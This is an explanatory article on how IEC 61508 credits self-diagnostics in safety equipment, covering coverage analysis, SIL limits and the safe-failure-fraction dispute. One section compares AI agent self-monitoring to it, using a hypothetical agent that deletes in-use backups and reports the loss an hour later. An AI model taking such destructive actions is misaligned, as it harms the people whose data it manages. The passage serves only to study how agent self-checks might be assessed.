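# Credit for self-diagnostics in functional safety, and what an AI agent's self-monitoring would need to earn it

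## Self-diagnostics and the credit they can earn

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working when needed, such as the system that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. Much of this equipment runs automatic tests on itself, called self-diagnostics. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, allows the designer of a system with good self-diagnostics to calculate a lower risk for it, or use it for a more demanding job, than the same hardware would justify without them. Engineers call this taking credit for the diagnostics, and the standard sets conditions for doing so.

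### A pressure trip that tests itself

A vessel in a chemical plant can have a shut-off valve on its feed pipe. A transmitter measures the pressure in the vessel, and a controller compares the reading with a limit. If the reading is above the limit, the controller cuts power to the valve and a spring closes it. The pressure may not get that high for years. In the meantime, a memory cell in the controller may stick, or the processor may hang with its output still on, holding the valve open. Nobody in the plant would notice either fault until the pressure rose above the limit and the valve failed to close.

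The controller runs tests between its ordinary tasks. It writes patterns into memory and reads them back, and it has the processor do a calculation with a known answer. If a result is wrong, a separate circuit cuts power to the valve, and the plant shuts down even if the pressure is normal.

The safety function here is to close the valve when the pressure is too high. In a draft of the standard's definitions, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997), the Geneva body that publishes the standard, tied each safety function to one specific hazardous event, so the trip protects against overpressure and earns no credit for a toxic leak elsewhere on the site. Closing the valve puts the vessel in its safe state, the condition in which the hazard cannot occur. The current definitions, in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*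 (2010), include a note that in some situations a safe state exists only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, switching everything off does not make an aircraft in flight safe.

### Kinds of failure

The hung processor is a dangerous failure because it stops the safety function from working when the plant needs it. If the controller's output circuit burns out instead, the valve loses power and closes for no reason. This is a safe failure because it cannot burst the vessel, though the plant may lose a day's production. Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on the function as well as the part. A valve stuck shut is safe on this feed pipe but would be dangerous on a pipe that carried cooling water.

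*Safe vs Dangerous*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that the 2010 edition added two more categories of failure. A "no effect" failure occurs in an element that helps to carry out the safety function, but the failure does not affect that function. A "no part" failure occurs in a component that has no role in the function. A designer can therefore no longer improve a system's figures by counting faults in irrelevant components as safe.

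Dangerous failures divide again into detected and undetected. In its 1997 draft, the IEC counted a failure as detected if anything revealed it, including an operator's inspection or normal operation. But in the reliability calculations, "dangerous detected" covers only failures that the automatic diagnostics find. Dangerous undetected failures matter most because they remain in the equipment unnoticed.

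A proof test is a periodic check for failures that the automatic tests have missed, so that technicians can restore the system to close to new condition. On the pressure trip, a technician might feed the controller a false high reading once a year and watch the valve close. The 1997 draft set a target of finding every dangerous failure this way, but noted that this is hard to achieve for all but simple systems.

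The remaining distinction, between random and systematic failures, concerns causes. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or degradation. Nobody can predict when a given memory chip will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of chips is fairly steady, so engineers can estimate it. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or use. Suppose the vessel can stand 10 bar and an engineer types in a limit of 16. The memory and processor work perfectly and every self-test passes, but the trip will fail to act every time the pressure passes 10 bar. Replacing the controller with a new one that has the same settings won't fix this. The IEC stated more generally in 1997 that repair without modification will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place.

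The standard handles random hardware failures with a calculation. For systematic failures, IEC accepts that the probability generally cannot be quantified, and sets requirements for how people specify, design, check and maintain the system. A designer who has met all of these requirements may treat the numerical target as achieved. Diagnostics earn credit mostly in the calculation. The 1997 draft counted only hardware failures in diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect.

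### The targets

The required reliability of a safety function is graded in four safety integrity levels (SILs). The numerical target for each level depends on how often the function has to act. In low-demand mode, which the current edition limits to one demand a year, the measure is PFDavg, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. The probability is averaged because it rises between proof tests, as hidden failures accumulate, and drops after each test. For functions that act more often or continuously, the measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. One example is a guard that stops a press whenever a hand enters, which may have to act many times a day.

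| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | Risk reduction factor (1/PFDavg) | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

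One measure is a probability and the other is a frequency, so a figure in one column cannot be inferred from a figure in the other. A PFH of 10⁻⁷, the upper edge of SIL 3, corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of operation. IEC allows no target below 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, because it considers these limits to be about what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

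A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from transmitter to valve. A supplier can state that a processor is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but the processor has no SIL of its own.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from a cross-industry group, gives figures for a larger version of the pressure trip. This version has three transmitters, any two of which can trigger the trip, followed by two processors and two valves, though only one of each is needed. With a yearly proof test, PFDavg is 0.00129, which is in the SIL 2 band and a little short of SIL 3. The risk reduction factor is 777, so if the pressure would otherwise run too high once every ten years, the trip reduces that to once in nearly 8,000 years.

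The valves account for about four fifths of that 0.00129. The transmitters contribute nearly all the rest, and the electronics between the transmitters and the valves, including the processors, contribute less than 0.2 percent. In the Association's data, a processor fails dangerously about 1.3 times per million hours, almost exactly as often as a pressure transmitter. But the transmitter's diagnostics miss 0.5 of those failures per million hours, while the processor's miss 0.005. A single processor would suffer an undetected dangerous failure about once in 23,000 years. This hundredfold gap in undetected failures explains much of the difference between the transmitters' and processors' contributions, but not all of it, because they also differ in how they are wired together and in how far they share causes of failure.

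The same slides show how much the result depends on proof tests. The 61508 Association compares a typical valve test with field data on how such valves fail. Stroking the valve reveals a failure to close, and timing the stroke reveals slow closing, but the procedure includes no leak test, and internal leaks make up 15% of failures. The proof test therefore finds 85% of the valve's failures. The Association then takes a slightly more cautious calculation, with a risk reduction factor of 717, and allows for similar gaps in the tests of all the equipment. The factor falls to 295. The function stays in SIL 2, but the same hardware is credited with less than half the risk reduction.

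### Three forms of credit

The most direct credit is a lower calculated failure probability. With yearly proof tests, an undetected failure remains in the equipment for six months on average. The Association's example allows eight hours to fix a processor once its diagnostics have found a fault. Diagnostics therefore lower PFDavg by turning undetected failures into detected ones.

Diagnostics that detect more of a design's dangerous failures can also raise the maximum SIL it may claim. IEC 61508 sets this limit according to the design's redundancy and the quality of its diagnostics, regardless of the calculated probability of failure.

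The third credit is a smaller allowance for common-cause failure, where one event, such as overheating in a shared cabinet, disables both channels of a redundant pair. For the processors in its example, the Association assumes that 2% of undetected failures and 1% of detected failures affect both channels.

The IEC publishes these rules but does not certify compliance with them. Independent certification bodies and assessors do that. In practice, an engineer claims credit and provides evidence for it, and an assessor accepts or refuses the claim.

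### The standard and its editions

IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable electronic systems, in any industry. Of its seven parts, the first three contain the general, hardware and software requirements, the fourth contains the definitions, and the last three give guidance and examples. An analysis of the hazard, not the standard itself, determines the SIL that a particular function needs.

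One of the main purposes of IEC 61508 is to serve as the basis for standards in particular sectors. IEC 61511, collected in IEC (2026), covers process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Its main part dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. IEC 62061 covers machinery, and IEC (2026) issued a consolidated version of it in March. ISO 26262 adapts the same ideas for cars and replaces the SIL with four grades of its own, ASIL A to D. Each of these standards follows its own timetable, so a new edition of IEC 61508 does not immediately change the rules for a refinery or a car.

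The first edition came out in parts between 1998 and 2000. IEC published the second on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010), and it is still in force in early December 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. IEC registered the final text of Part 2, on hardware, on 29 May 2026 and that of Part 3, on software, on 1 June. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), as did the votes on Parts 2 and 3, but all three parts were still listed as in development afterwards.

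The change of edition directly affects credit for self-tests. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures among the changes to Part 2, and the new Part 1 clarifies how far the standard's scope extends to artificial intelligence. Wording also differs between older versions. The 1997 draft described the hourly measure as a probability of dangerous failure per hour, while the 2010 text describes it as an average frequency. Anyone who claims credit during the change of edition should name the edition behind each clause and figure.

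### The same claim for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or using other software, often without a person approving each step. Some agents check their own work as they go. Suppose an agent told to delete old backups lists the folder first, finds that the files are in use, and stops to ask. Another agent with the same task deletes the files, discovers the mistake an hour later and reports it.

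Both agents resemble the controller that tests its own memory. A check runs automatically during operation, finds something wrong, and leads to a stop or an alarm. The first agent's check came in time to prevent the loss, while the second's came too late, though an early report may still let someone recover the files.

Even so, the resemblance leaves out most of what an assessor would ask about the controller. The pressure trip has one named hazard and a valve position that counts as safe. For the agent, somebody would first have to say which errors are dangerous and whether stopping is safe at all, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The assessor would then need evidence of what share of its dangerous failures the agent detects, and whether it stops before the harm occurs. The assessor would also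 need a reason to believe that the agent's check can catch a misreading of the task, since the same misreading that led the agent to delete the wrong files could also let the deletion pass the check.

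## Measuring how many dangerous failures a self-test catches

Before an engineer can claim credit for the pressure trip's self-tests, someone has to estimate what share of the controller's dangerous failures the tests detect. The IEC's 1999 final draft of the first edition gives a procedure for this in Annex C of Part 2. The February 2025 draft of the third edition still covers the calculation in Annex C and keeps most of the supporting tables, but it moves the material on semiconductors into a new document, IEC 61508-2-1. The figures below come from the 1999 draft.

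### From a list of parts to a percentage

The analyst starts by listing the ways each component can fail and what each failure would do to the safety function. A resistor can break or short-circuit, and a memory cell can stick at one value. The analysis requires a block diagram, circuit schematics, and data on how often and in which ways each component fails. The IEC expects more detail at higher SILs, and a particularly thorough analysis where the design has no spare channel.

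Next, the analyst sorts the failures into safe and dangerous as if the diagnostics did not exist. A processor that hangs with its output on counts as a dangerous failure of the pressure trip, even if a watchdog timer would catch it within a second. If the analyst called it safe because of the watchdog, and then applied the watchdog's coverage to the remaining dangerous failures, the analysis would credit the same test twice.

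Each failure also needs a rate. The analyst can take rates from a recognised industry source and adjust them for the environment, though the IEC prefers data from the actual application. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours of operation.

The analyst then estimates what fraction of each component's dangerous failures the tests detect. Eligible tests include comparing two redundant signals, running a checksum over memory, sending a pulse through a control path, and checking for sensor readings outside the possible range. A different subsystem may run the test. The designer can claim no credit for a test in cases where it must not run because it could upset the equipment. The IEC accepts that tests may find every open or short circuit in simple parts such as resistors and transistors, but it limits what the designer can claim for processors and other complex parts.

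Finally, the analyst adds up the rates. Engineers call the whole process a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, or FMEDA. A sample row in the *FMEA handout* lists program storage as the component, a stuck data or address line as the fault, and program failure as the effect. The test is an 8-bit signature, a short code computed from the stored data, and its coverage is listed as medium.

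Here is an invented FMEDA for the controller in the pressure trip, with rates in failures per billion hours. Each part's coverage is within the IEC's limits for a plausible test.

| Part of the controller | Safe | Dangerous | Share detected | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 140 | 240 | 90% | 216 | 24 |
| Memory | 100 | 200 | 99% | 198 | 2 |
| Output circuit | 120 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
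| Clock and power supply | 40 | 60 | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 90% | 540 | 60 |

Two ratios come out of the totals. With λS for the total rate of safe failures, λD for dangerous failures and λDD for dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, they are:

Diagnostic coverage: DC = λDD / λD = 540 / 600 = 90%

Safe failure fraction: SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λD) = (400 + 540) / 1,000 = 94%

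Because the calculation adds up rates, the controller's overall coverage is a weighted average. The clock and power supply account for only a tenth of the dangerous failures but two fifths of the undetected ones. Raising their test coverage from 60% to 90% would cut the total of undetected failures from 60 to 42, while perfect memory tests would cut it only to 58.

DC goes into the calculation of failure probability, while SFF helps to determine the highest SIL that the design may claim. The same controller gives these results at three levels of overall coverage:

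| DC | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected | SFF | Undetected dangerous failures in 1,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 240 | 76% | about 2 a year |
| 90% | 540 | 60 | 94% | about 1 every 2 years |
| 99% | 594 | 6 | 99.4% | about 1 every 19 years |

Going from 90% to 99% looks like a small improvement, but it removes nine tenths of the undetected failures.

SFF is the easier of the two to misread. With no self-tests, this controller would still have an SFF of 40%, because 400 of its 1,000 failures are safe. The 1999 text also counted failures with no impact on safety as safe. Under that rule, adding circuitry that had 1,000 harmless failures per billion hours would raise the controller's SFF at 60% coverage from 76% to 88%, while all 240 undetected dangerous failures remained. The 2010 edition closed this gap by putting such failures in separate categories.

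Coverage figures also depend on which failures the supplier counts. *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability For Validation And Final Metrics*, a conference paper on chip verification, defines diagnostic coverage as detected failures divided by all failures, including safe ones. By that definition, the controller with 540 detected dangerous failures would score 54% if its tests found none of the safe failures and 94% if they found all of them. The IEC warns in Annex C that other definitions are in circulation and do not apply.

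### The three bands

The IEC groups coverage into low, medium and high, which it quantifies as 60%, 90% and 99%. Each band comes with a list of faults that the tests must, as a minimum, be able to detect. These are some of the entries, slightly simplified:

| Component | Low (60%) | Medium (90%) | High (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor registers | Data or address lines stuck at 0 or 1 | Also broken connections and short circuits between lines | Also memory cells that disturb one another, and access to no cell, the wrong cell or several cells |
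| Instruction coding and execution | Wrong coding or no execution | Wrong coding or wrong execution | "No definite failure assumption" |
| Program memory | Data or address lines stuck at 0 or 1 | Also broken connections and short circuits between lines | All faults that affect the stored data |
| Sensors | Stuck signal | Also broken connections, short circuits, drift and oscillation | Same as medium |

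Catching a high percentage of the faults on an easy list is therefore not enough to claim high coverage. A test that found every stuck line in the processor's registers but no short circuits would meet only the requirement for low coverage. The high-coverage requirement for instruction execution is the most demanding, because the designer cannot limit the claim to a list of expected faults. A processor can go wrong in too many ways for such a list to be complete.

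### Limits for each technique

An analyst who has just designed a test may be too optimistic about it. Annex A of Part 2 limits how much coverage a designer may claim for each type of test.

| What the test checks | At most low (60%) | At most medium (90%) | Up to high (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Software self-test with a limited number of patterns | Walking-bit self-test; self-test supported by hardware | Coded processing; reciprocal comparison between two processors |
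| Working memory | Parity bit; checkerboard or march test | Walk-path test | Error-detecting and correcting code; duplicate memory with comparison |
| Program memory | Modified checksum | 8-bit signature | 16-bit signature; duplicate copy |
| Program sequence | Watchdog with a time limit only | Watchdog that also rejects signals that come too early | Combined checks on timing and on the order of steps |

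A designer may use a technique that isn't in these tables if there is evidence for the coverage it achieves. To claim high coverage, the designer should include at least one high-coverage technique from each table, so excellent memory tests cannot make up for a weak watchdog.

The gap between the first two processor tests exists because the second can reveal faults that the first misses. Suppose a self-test writes all zeros into a register, then all ones, and reads back each pattern. It will find a bit stuck at either value. But if two neighbouring bits are shorted together, the register passes, because both patterns give those bits the same value. A walking-bit test moves a single 1 through the register, one position at a time. When the 1 reaches one of the shorted bits, the other also reads 1, which exposes the fault.

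A processor that tests itself this way can still miss faults for two reasons. The test uses chosen data and runs between the controller's real tasks, so it can miss a fault that appears only with other data or that comes and goes. The processor also checks its own results, so a fault in its comparison instruction can make a wrong answer pass.

Reciprocal comparison avoids the second weakness by using another processor. Each processor runs the task and checks its results against the other's, so a fault in one should show up as a disagreement. The IEC allows up to high coverage for this technique, depending on the quality of the comparison. The failure rates in the 61508 Association's example give its processor coverage of about 99.6%, which is higher than a software self-test with a few patterns could support.

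Coded processing can also reach high coverage, and it needs only one processor. The program stores its numbers in a form that makes most errors detectable. Suppose it multiplies every number by 97. To add 5 and 8, the processor adds 485 and 776 and gets 1,261, which is 97 times 13. Flipping a single bit of the result would change it by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the wrong result would fail a divisibility check. A completely random wrong result would pass about once in 97 times. Practical codes use much larger constants and add a label to each variable to catch cases where the processor uses the wrong number. The check covers the real calculation on the real data, and a small separate circuit can do the final comparison, so that step doesn't rely on the processor being checked.

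Some limits depend on how the equipment operates. The IEC allows at most low coverage for monitoring normal operation when the safety function acts rarely, and at most medium when it acts often. For an emergency shutdown system, it says the coverage from such monitoring is generally low or none. A trip that has not acted for years gives a monitor little to observe. Comparing redundant inputs qualifies for high coverage only if the data change between tests, because two inputs stuck at the same normal reading would still agree.

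### Checking the estimate

An FMEDA is still an estimate, and the analyst can check it in several ways. One is fault insertion, in which a tester creates a fault, for example by holding a pin at zero volts, and sees whether the diagnostics react. The IEC considers this more effective for individual components than for larger units. Testers can do much the same with an AI agent by planting mistakes in its work.

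Engineers can simulate faults that nobody could create by hand inside a chip. Annex C also allows them to calculate coverage from a computer model of the circuit, detailed down to single transistors if necessary. *Verifying generic IEC 61508 CPU self-tests with fault injection* (Preschern, Kajtazovic and colleagues, 2013) used this approach for self-tests meant to run on any type of processor. It simulated two processors, a Plasma/MIPS and a LEON3, and measured what share of the injected faults the tests detected. *Generic Safety CPU test framework* (Preschern, 2013), the published code, includes a script that injects faults into chosen registers of the simulated processor. Its test programs include a sorting routine and a hash function, which exercise the processor's parts indirectly. SemiWiki, a trade site on chip design, describes the FMEDA report as the final product of a fault-injection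 campaign, so the measured results can replace the analyst's first estimates.

The third source of evidence is field experience. The IEC requires enough data for the claimed safety integrity, with a one-sided confidence limit of at least 70%. This means that if the true value were worse than claimed, results as good as those observed would occur no more than 30% of the time.

Suppose an engineer applies this rule directly to coverage, and the diagnostics have caught every dangerous failure so far. Twelve failures would support a claim of 90% coverage, because a test with 90% coverage would catch all twelve with probability 0.9¹², or 28%. A claim of 99% would require 120 failures without a miss, or 299 at the stricter confidence level of 95%. The example controller fails dangerously 600 times per billion hours, so 120 failures would take about 23,000 controllers running for a year. The plants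 would also have to record every failure found in proof tests, or the data would omit failures the diagnostics missed. Few suppliers of a new controller could wait for that, so fault injection is the more practical evidence for high coverage.

### Measured coverage of processor self-tests

*Measurement of Fault Latency in a Digital Avionic Mini Processor* (McGough and Swern, 1981) describes an early experiment for NASA that compared a self-test's coverage target with the coverage it achieved. The experiment studied the BDX-930, a flight-control computer made by Bendix, where McGough and Swern worked. A programmer wrote the self-test with a single requirement, to detect at least 95% of faults. It had 241 subtests and ran 2,000 instructions in 3 milliseconds.

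McGough and Swern then ran the self-test on a detailed software emulation of the processor and injected one fault at a time. Each fault held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 for the whole run, or altered one bit of the memory that held the processor's internal instructions. They chose the faults at random, giving more weight to devices with higher failure rates. They placed the faults at the logic gates inside the chips in one series and at the chips' external pins in the other.

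| Where the fault was | Faults counted | Detected | Coverage, with 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip pins | 189 | 185 | 97.9% ± 2.0 points |
| Gates inside the chips | 229 | 198 | 86.5% ± 4.4 points |

The same program met its target on pin faults and clearly missed it on gate faults. At the time, engineers who injected faults into real hardware usually did so at the pins, so a conventional check would have confirmed the 95% figure. For a controller with 600 dangerous failures per billion hours, the pin-fault result would mean that about 13 of them go undetected, and the gate-fault result about 81.

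Neither figure directly measures the BDX-930's true coverage. McGough and Swern had little or no data on how chips of that kind fail, so in one series they assumed that a chip's failures were spread evenly over its gates, and in the other, over its pins. They also counted any fault that could change a computation, whereas the IEC's DC counts only dangerous failures. But the comparison shows how much the choice of fault model can affect the coverage figure.

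The treatment of harmless faults also affects measured coverage. Of the 300 gate faults originally injected, McGough and Swern excluded 71 that could not affect any computation, such as faults on an unused output. Counting them as missed would have cut coverage from 86.5% to 66%, and counting them as detected would have raised it to about 90%.

In 103 of the self-test's 198 gate-level detections, no particular subtest found the fault. The faulty processor usually jumped out of the program, and the final count of passed subtests was wrong when the time ran out. In an aircraft, hardware outside the processor would read that count and disconnect the computer. About half of the detections therefore depended on checking whether the processor had finished properly, and they would be weak evidence if the processor alone decided whether it had passed. At most 46 of the 241 subtests detected a gate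 fault in this sample.

Comparison between processors also missed many faults. In a separate set of runs, McGough and Swern compared the outputs of a faulty and a healthy processor running the same ordinary program. In three short programs, about 60% of gate faults had produced no difference after eight repetitions. Some of those faults were harmless, but even after a correction for them, nearly half of the real faults remained undetected. A comparison can reveal a fault only if the fault changes the output of the program being run, so high coverage requires a varied workload or additional tests.

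More recent work on a modern processor core points the same way. Cantoro, Grosso and colleagues, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Software-Based Self-Test Programs for Static Cell-Aware Test*, simulated five openly available libraries of self-tests on a core with the RISC-V instruction set. The developers of the libraries had aimed them at stuck-at faults, where a connection stays at 0 or 1. Cantoro and colleagues measured how they did on those faults and on two other kinds:

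| Fault model | Number of faults | Coverage across the five libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at: a connection stays at 0 or 1 | 141,990 | 80–83% |
| Cell-aware: a short or break inside a standard circuit block, based on its physical layout | 480,362 | 83–87% |
| Gate-exhaustive: a fault that appears only for one exact combination of a gate's inputs | 206,718 | 43–49% |

The result for cell-aware faults is encouraging because the libraries detected a slightly larger share of them than of the faults they originally targeted, and cell-aware faults are closer to physical defects. The gate-exhaustive list is deliberately hard, and many of its faults may match no real defect, so 43–49% is a poor estimate of coverage in the field. The figure does show how many input combinations the tests never apply, or apply without the effect reaching an output.

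Coverage also varied widely within the core. All five libraries found at least 93% of stuck-at faults in the multiplier, but at most 18% in the debugging unit and 21% in the small block that controls interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current task for an urgent one. If the safety function never uses the debugging unit, an FMEDA would leave out that unit's faults, but this would raise the best library's overall figure by only about one percentage point. A trip that relies on interrupts to read its pressure sensor would need another test for the interrupt block.

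On stuck-at and cell-aware faults, all of these self-tests scored between the IEC's low value of 60% and its medium value of 90%, as did the BDX-930 program on gate faults. Limiting them to 60% would therefore understate their coverage. The comparison is rough because the studies counted faults in the whole processor, and Cantoro and colleagues left out the circuits that store data from one clock cycle to the next. Still, it supports asking for a measured figure before accepting medium coverage for a software self-test.

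Cantoro and colleagues note that functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 require diagnostic coverage but do not explicitly specify which fault models to use in measuring it, and that tests for equipment in service still rely mainly on stuck-at faults. Simulation time may be part of the reason. For one of the five libraries, simulating the stuck-at faults took 29 minutes, while simulating the cell-aware faults took 204 hours.

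## How coverage changes the permitted safety level and the calculated risk

An engineer uses the coverage figure for the pressure trip's controller in two tests. The first calculates how likely the controller is to be out of action when the pressure gets too high. The second uses a table to find the highest SIL that the design may claim, given its SFF and its redundancy. The lower result is the limit for the design. Lundteigen and Rausand call this the weakest link principle in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. If the calculation gives SIL 3 and the table gives SIL 2, the hardware supports a claim of SIL 2.

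### The architectural limit

Using the table requires the element's hardware fault tolerance (HFT), the number of faults it can have and still perform the safety function. A single controller has an HFT of 0, because one dangerous fault can disable it. Two controllers, either of which can close the valve, have an HFT of 1. Three transmitters also have an HFT of 1 when it takes any two to trigger the trip, because the trip still works with one dead transmitter but not with two.

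Diagnostics do not count towards HFT. A watchdog that catches a hung processor leaves the controller's HFT at 0, and the designer gets credit for the watchdog through the SFF instead. IEC also treats a fault that directly causes other faults as a single fault. A designer may leave out a very unlikely fault, such as a solid mechanical linkage breaking, but must justify and document the omission.

For type B elements, which include most complex electronics, the highest SIL is:

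| SFF | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

These values appear in the 1999 draft, and *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the same values for the 2010 edition. Moving down one row or across one column usually adds one level, so a designer who is one level short can improve the diagnostics or add a channel. The example controller, with 90% coverage and an SFF of 94%, qualifies for SIL 2 on its own. It would need an SFF of 99% or a second controller to qualify for SIL 3.

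The limit for type A elements is one level higher than for type B in each of the first three rows, up to the maximum of SIL 4, and the same in the last row. With an SFF below 60%, a single type A element is therefore limited to SIL 1, while a single type B element is not permitted at any SIL.

An element is type A only if the failure modes of all its components are well defined, its behaviour under fault can be completely determined, and dependable field data support its claimed failure rates. Lundteigen gives valves, switches and electromechanical devices without programmed logic as typical examples. Controllers are usually type B because nobody can be certain of every way a processor and its software can fail, or of how the controller will then behave. One such component makes the whole subsystem type B. Among sensors, a simple transmitter with a long record of use may qualify as type A,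 but a "smart" one that sends messages over a network relies on its own processors and is usually type B.

In a chain of single elements, the lowest limit applies to the whole function. Lundteigen works through a SIL 2 function with a type B transmitter at 85% SFF, a type B controller at 95% and a type A valve at 62%. The controller and the valve can stay single, but the transmitter reaches only SIL 1, so the designer has to add a second one. When different channels work in parallel, the limit is the highest limit of any channel plus one level for each fault the arrangement tolerates.

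### The calculated probability

For a single channel, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand is approximately:

PFDavg ≈ (λDU × T₁ / 2) + (λDD × MTTR)

- λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss.
- T₁ is the time between proof tests.
- λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect.
- MTTR is the mean time to restoration, the average time from the occurrence of a fault until the equipment works again.

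Each term multiplies how often a kind of failure occurs by how long it disables the channel. An undetected failure lasts half the proof-test interval on average, and a detected one lasts only until someone repairs it. In IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), MTTR includes the time to detect the fault, the wait for a repair, and the repair itself.

The formula in the 2010 edition, as the 61508 Association presents it, also adds the time to repair a failure found in a proof test. Including an eight-hour repair increases the controller's result by less than 0.2%.

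The example controller has 60 undetected and 540 detected dangerous failures per billion hours. With a proof test every 8,760 hours (one year) and an eight-hour restoration time:

PFDavg ≈ (60 × 10⁻⁹ × 4,380) + (540 × 10⁻⁹ × 8) = 2.63 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.04 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 range, but the architectural limit allows only SIL 2. The limit also decides the result at other levels of coverage:

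| DC | PFDavg | SIL range of PFDavg | SFF | Highest SIL allowed for a single type B channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 40% | No claim |
| 60% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 76% | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | 94% | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 | 99.4% | SIL 3 |

More frequent proof tests lower the calculated risk but don't raise the permitted safety level. Monthly tests would reduce the PFDavg of the controller without diagnostics to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, slightly better than with 90% coverage and yearly tests. But its SFF would still be 40%, so it would not qualify for any safety level as a single channel.

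The benefit of detection also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a spare part takes 30 days to arrive and the plant keeps running without protection. The detected failures would then contribute 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, more than the undetected ones, and PFDavg would rise to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the controller closes the valve as soon as it finds a fault, as in the pressure trip, the vessel is safe during the repair and detected failures add almost nothing to PFDavg. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook widely used in the Norwegian oil industry, recommends keeping known downtime separate from PFD because some plants shut down during a repair and others add temporary protection.

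The SIL ranges in the table are a guide only to the controller's own quality, because the target applies to the whole function. The 61508 Association's failure rates give a PFDavg of about 2.2 × 10⁻³ for one transmitter and 9.2 × 10⁻³ for one valve assembly, with yearly tests. Adding the controller at 90% coverage brings the total to 1.17 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 range and gives a risk reduction factor of 85. Raising the controller's coverage to 99% would increase the factor only to 87. Testing the valve every six months instead would increase it to about 140, enough for SIL 2. Improving the controller's diagnostics may therefore raise the controller's architectural limit but reduce the plant's risk very little.

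### Why the calculation is not enough

In the 1999 draft, IEC says the limits are meant to make the architecture robust enough for the complexity of the equipment. Lundteigen calls them "brake pads" on trust in the calculation, because an optimistic failure rate can make a design look better than it will be in use and tempt the designer to leave out a channel.

*Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) lists several reasons for doubting a calculated PFDavg. The failure data are uncertain, and the analyst may have missed some failure modes. The calculation covers random hardware failures and usually leaves out software. The result is also an average, so it understates the risk late in the test interval. Just before a proof test, the example controller's probability of failure reaches about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, twice the average.

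These are good reasons for a limit, but they do not show that SFF is the right basis for it. Engineers have argued about this for at least twenty years.

### The dispute over safe failures

Since SFF counts safe failures as well as detected dangerous ones, a designer can raise it by making the equipment fail safely more often.

The 2010 edition no longer lets designers do this with harmless failures, a loophole that Lundteigen and Rausand had criticised in 2006. That edition counts a failure as safe only if it triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, or makes such a false trigger more likely. Hauge and colleagues had already corrected their own method in a similar way.

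The new definition only partly solved the problem, because failures that cause unnecessary trips still raise the SFF. At 60% coverage, the example controller has 400 safe failures per billion hours, an SFF of 76% and a limit of SIL 1. If a cheaper output circuit raised the safe failures to 1,800, the SFF would reach 90% and the limit would rise to SIL 2. The controller would still have 240 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, and it would shut the plant down unnecessarily about once in 63 years instead of once in 285.

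The same thing can happen with realistic figures. The 61508 Association's data for a shut-off valve with its actuator give 2.0 safe, 0.3 detected dangerous and 1.5 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. The SFF is 60.5%, just above the 60% that a single type A valve needs for SIL 2. If the manufacturer reduced the safe failures to 1.9, the SFF would fall to 59.5% and the valve would be limited to SIL 1, even though it would be no less likely to close when needed and would close by mistake less often.

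According to the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a process-industry magazine, a SIL 3 function needs three valves in series if their SFF is below 60% but only two if it is 60% or more, so manufacturers have always tried to show that their valves reach 60%.

Unnecessary trips also reduce safety. Hauge and colleagues mention emissions from flaring (burning off gas) and the hazards of restarting the process. Lundteigen and Rausand add wear on the equipment and a loss of confidence in alarms. They proposed replacing SFF with a diagnostic failure fraction, the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all failures. The controller at 60% coverage would have a fraction of 36%, and the change to a cheaper output circuit would lower it to 15% instead of raising it. IEC would have had to set new thresholds for this measure.

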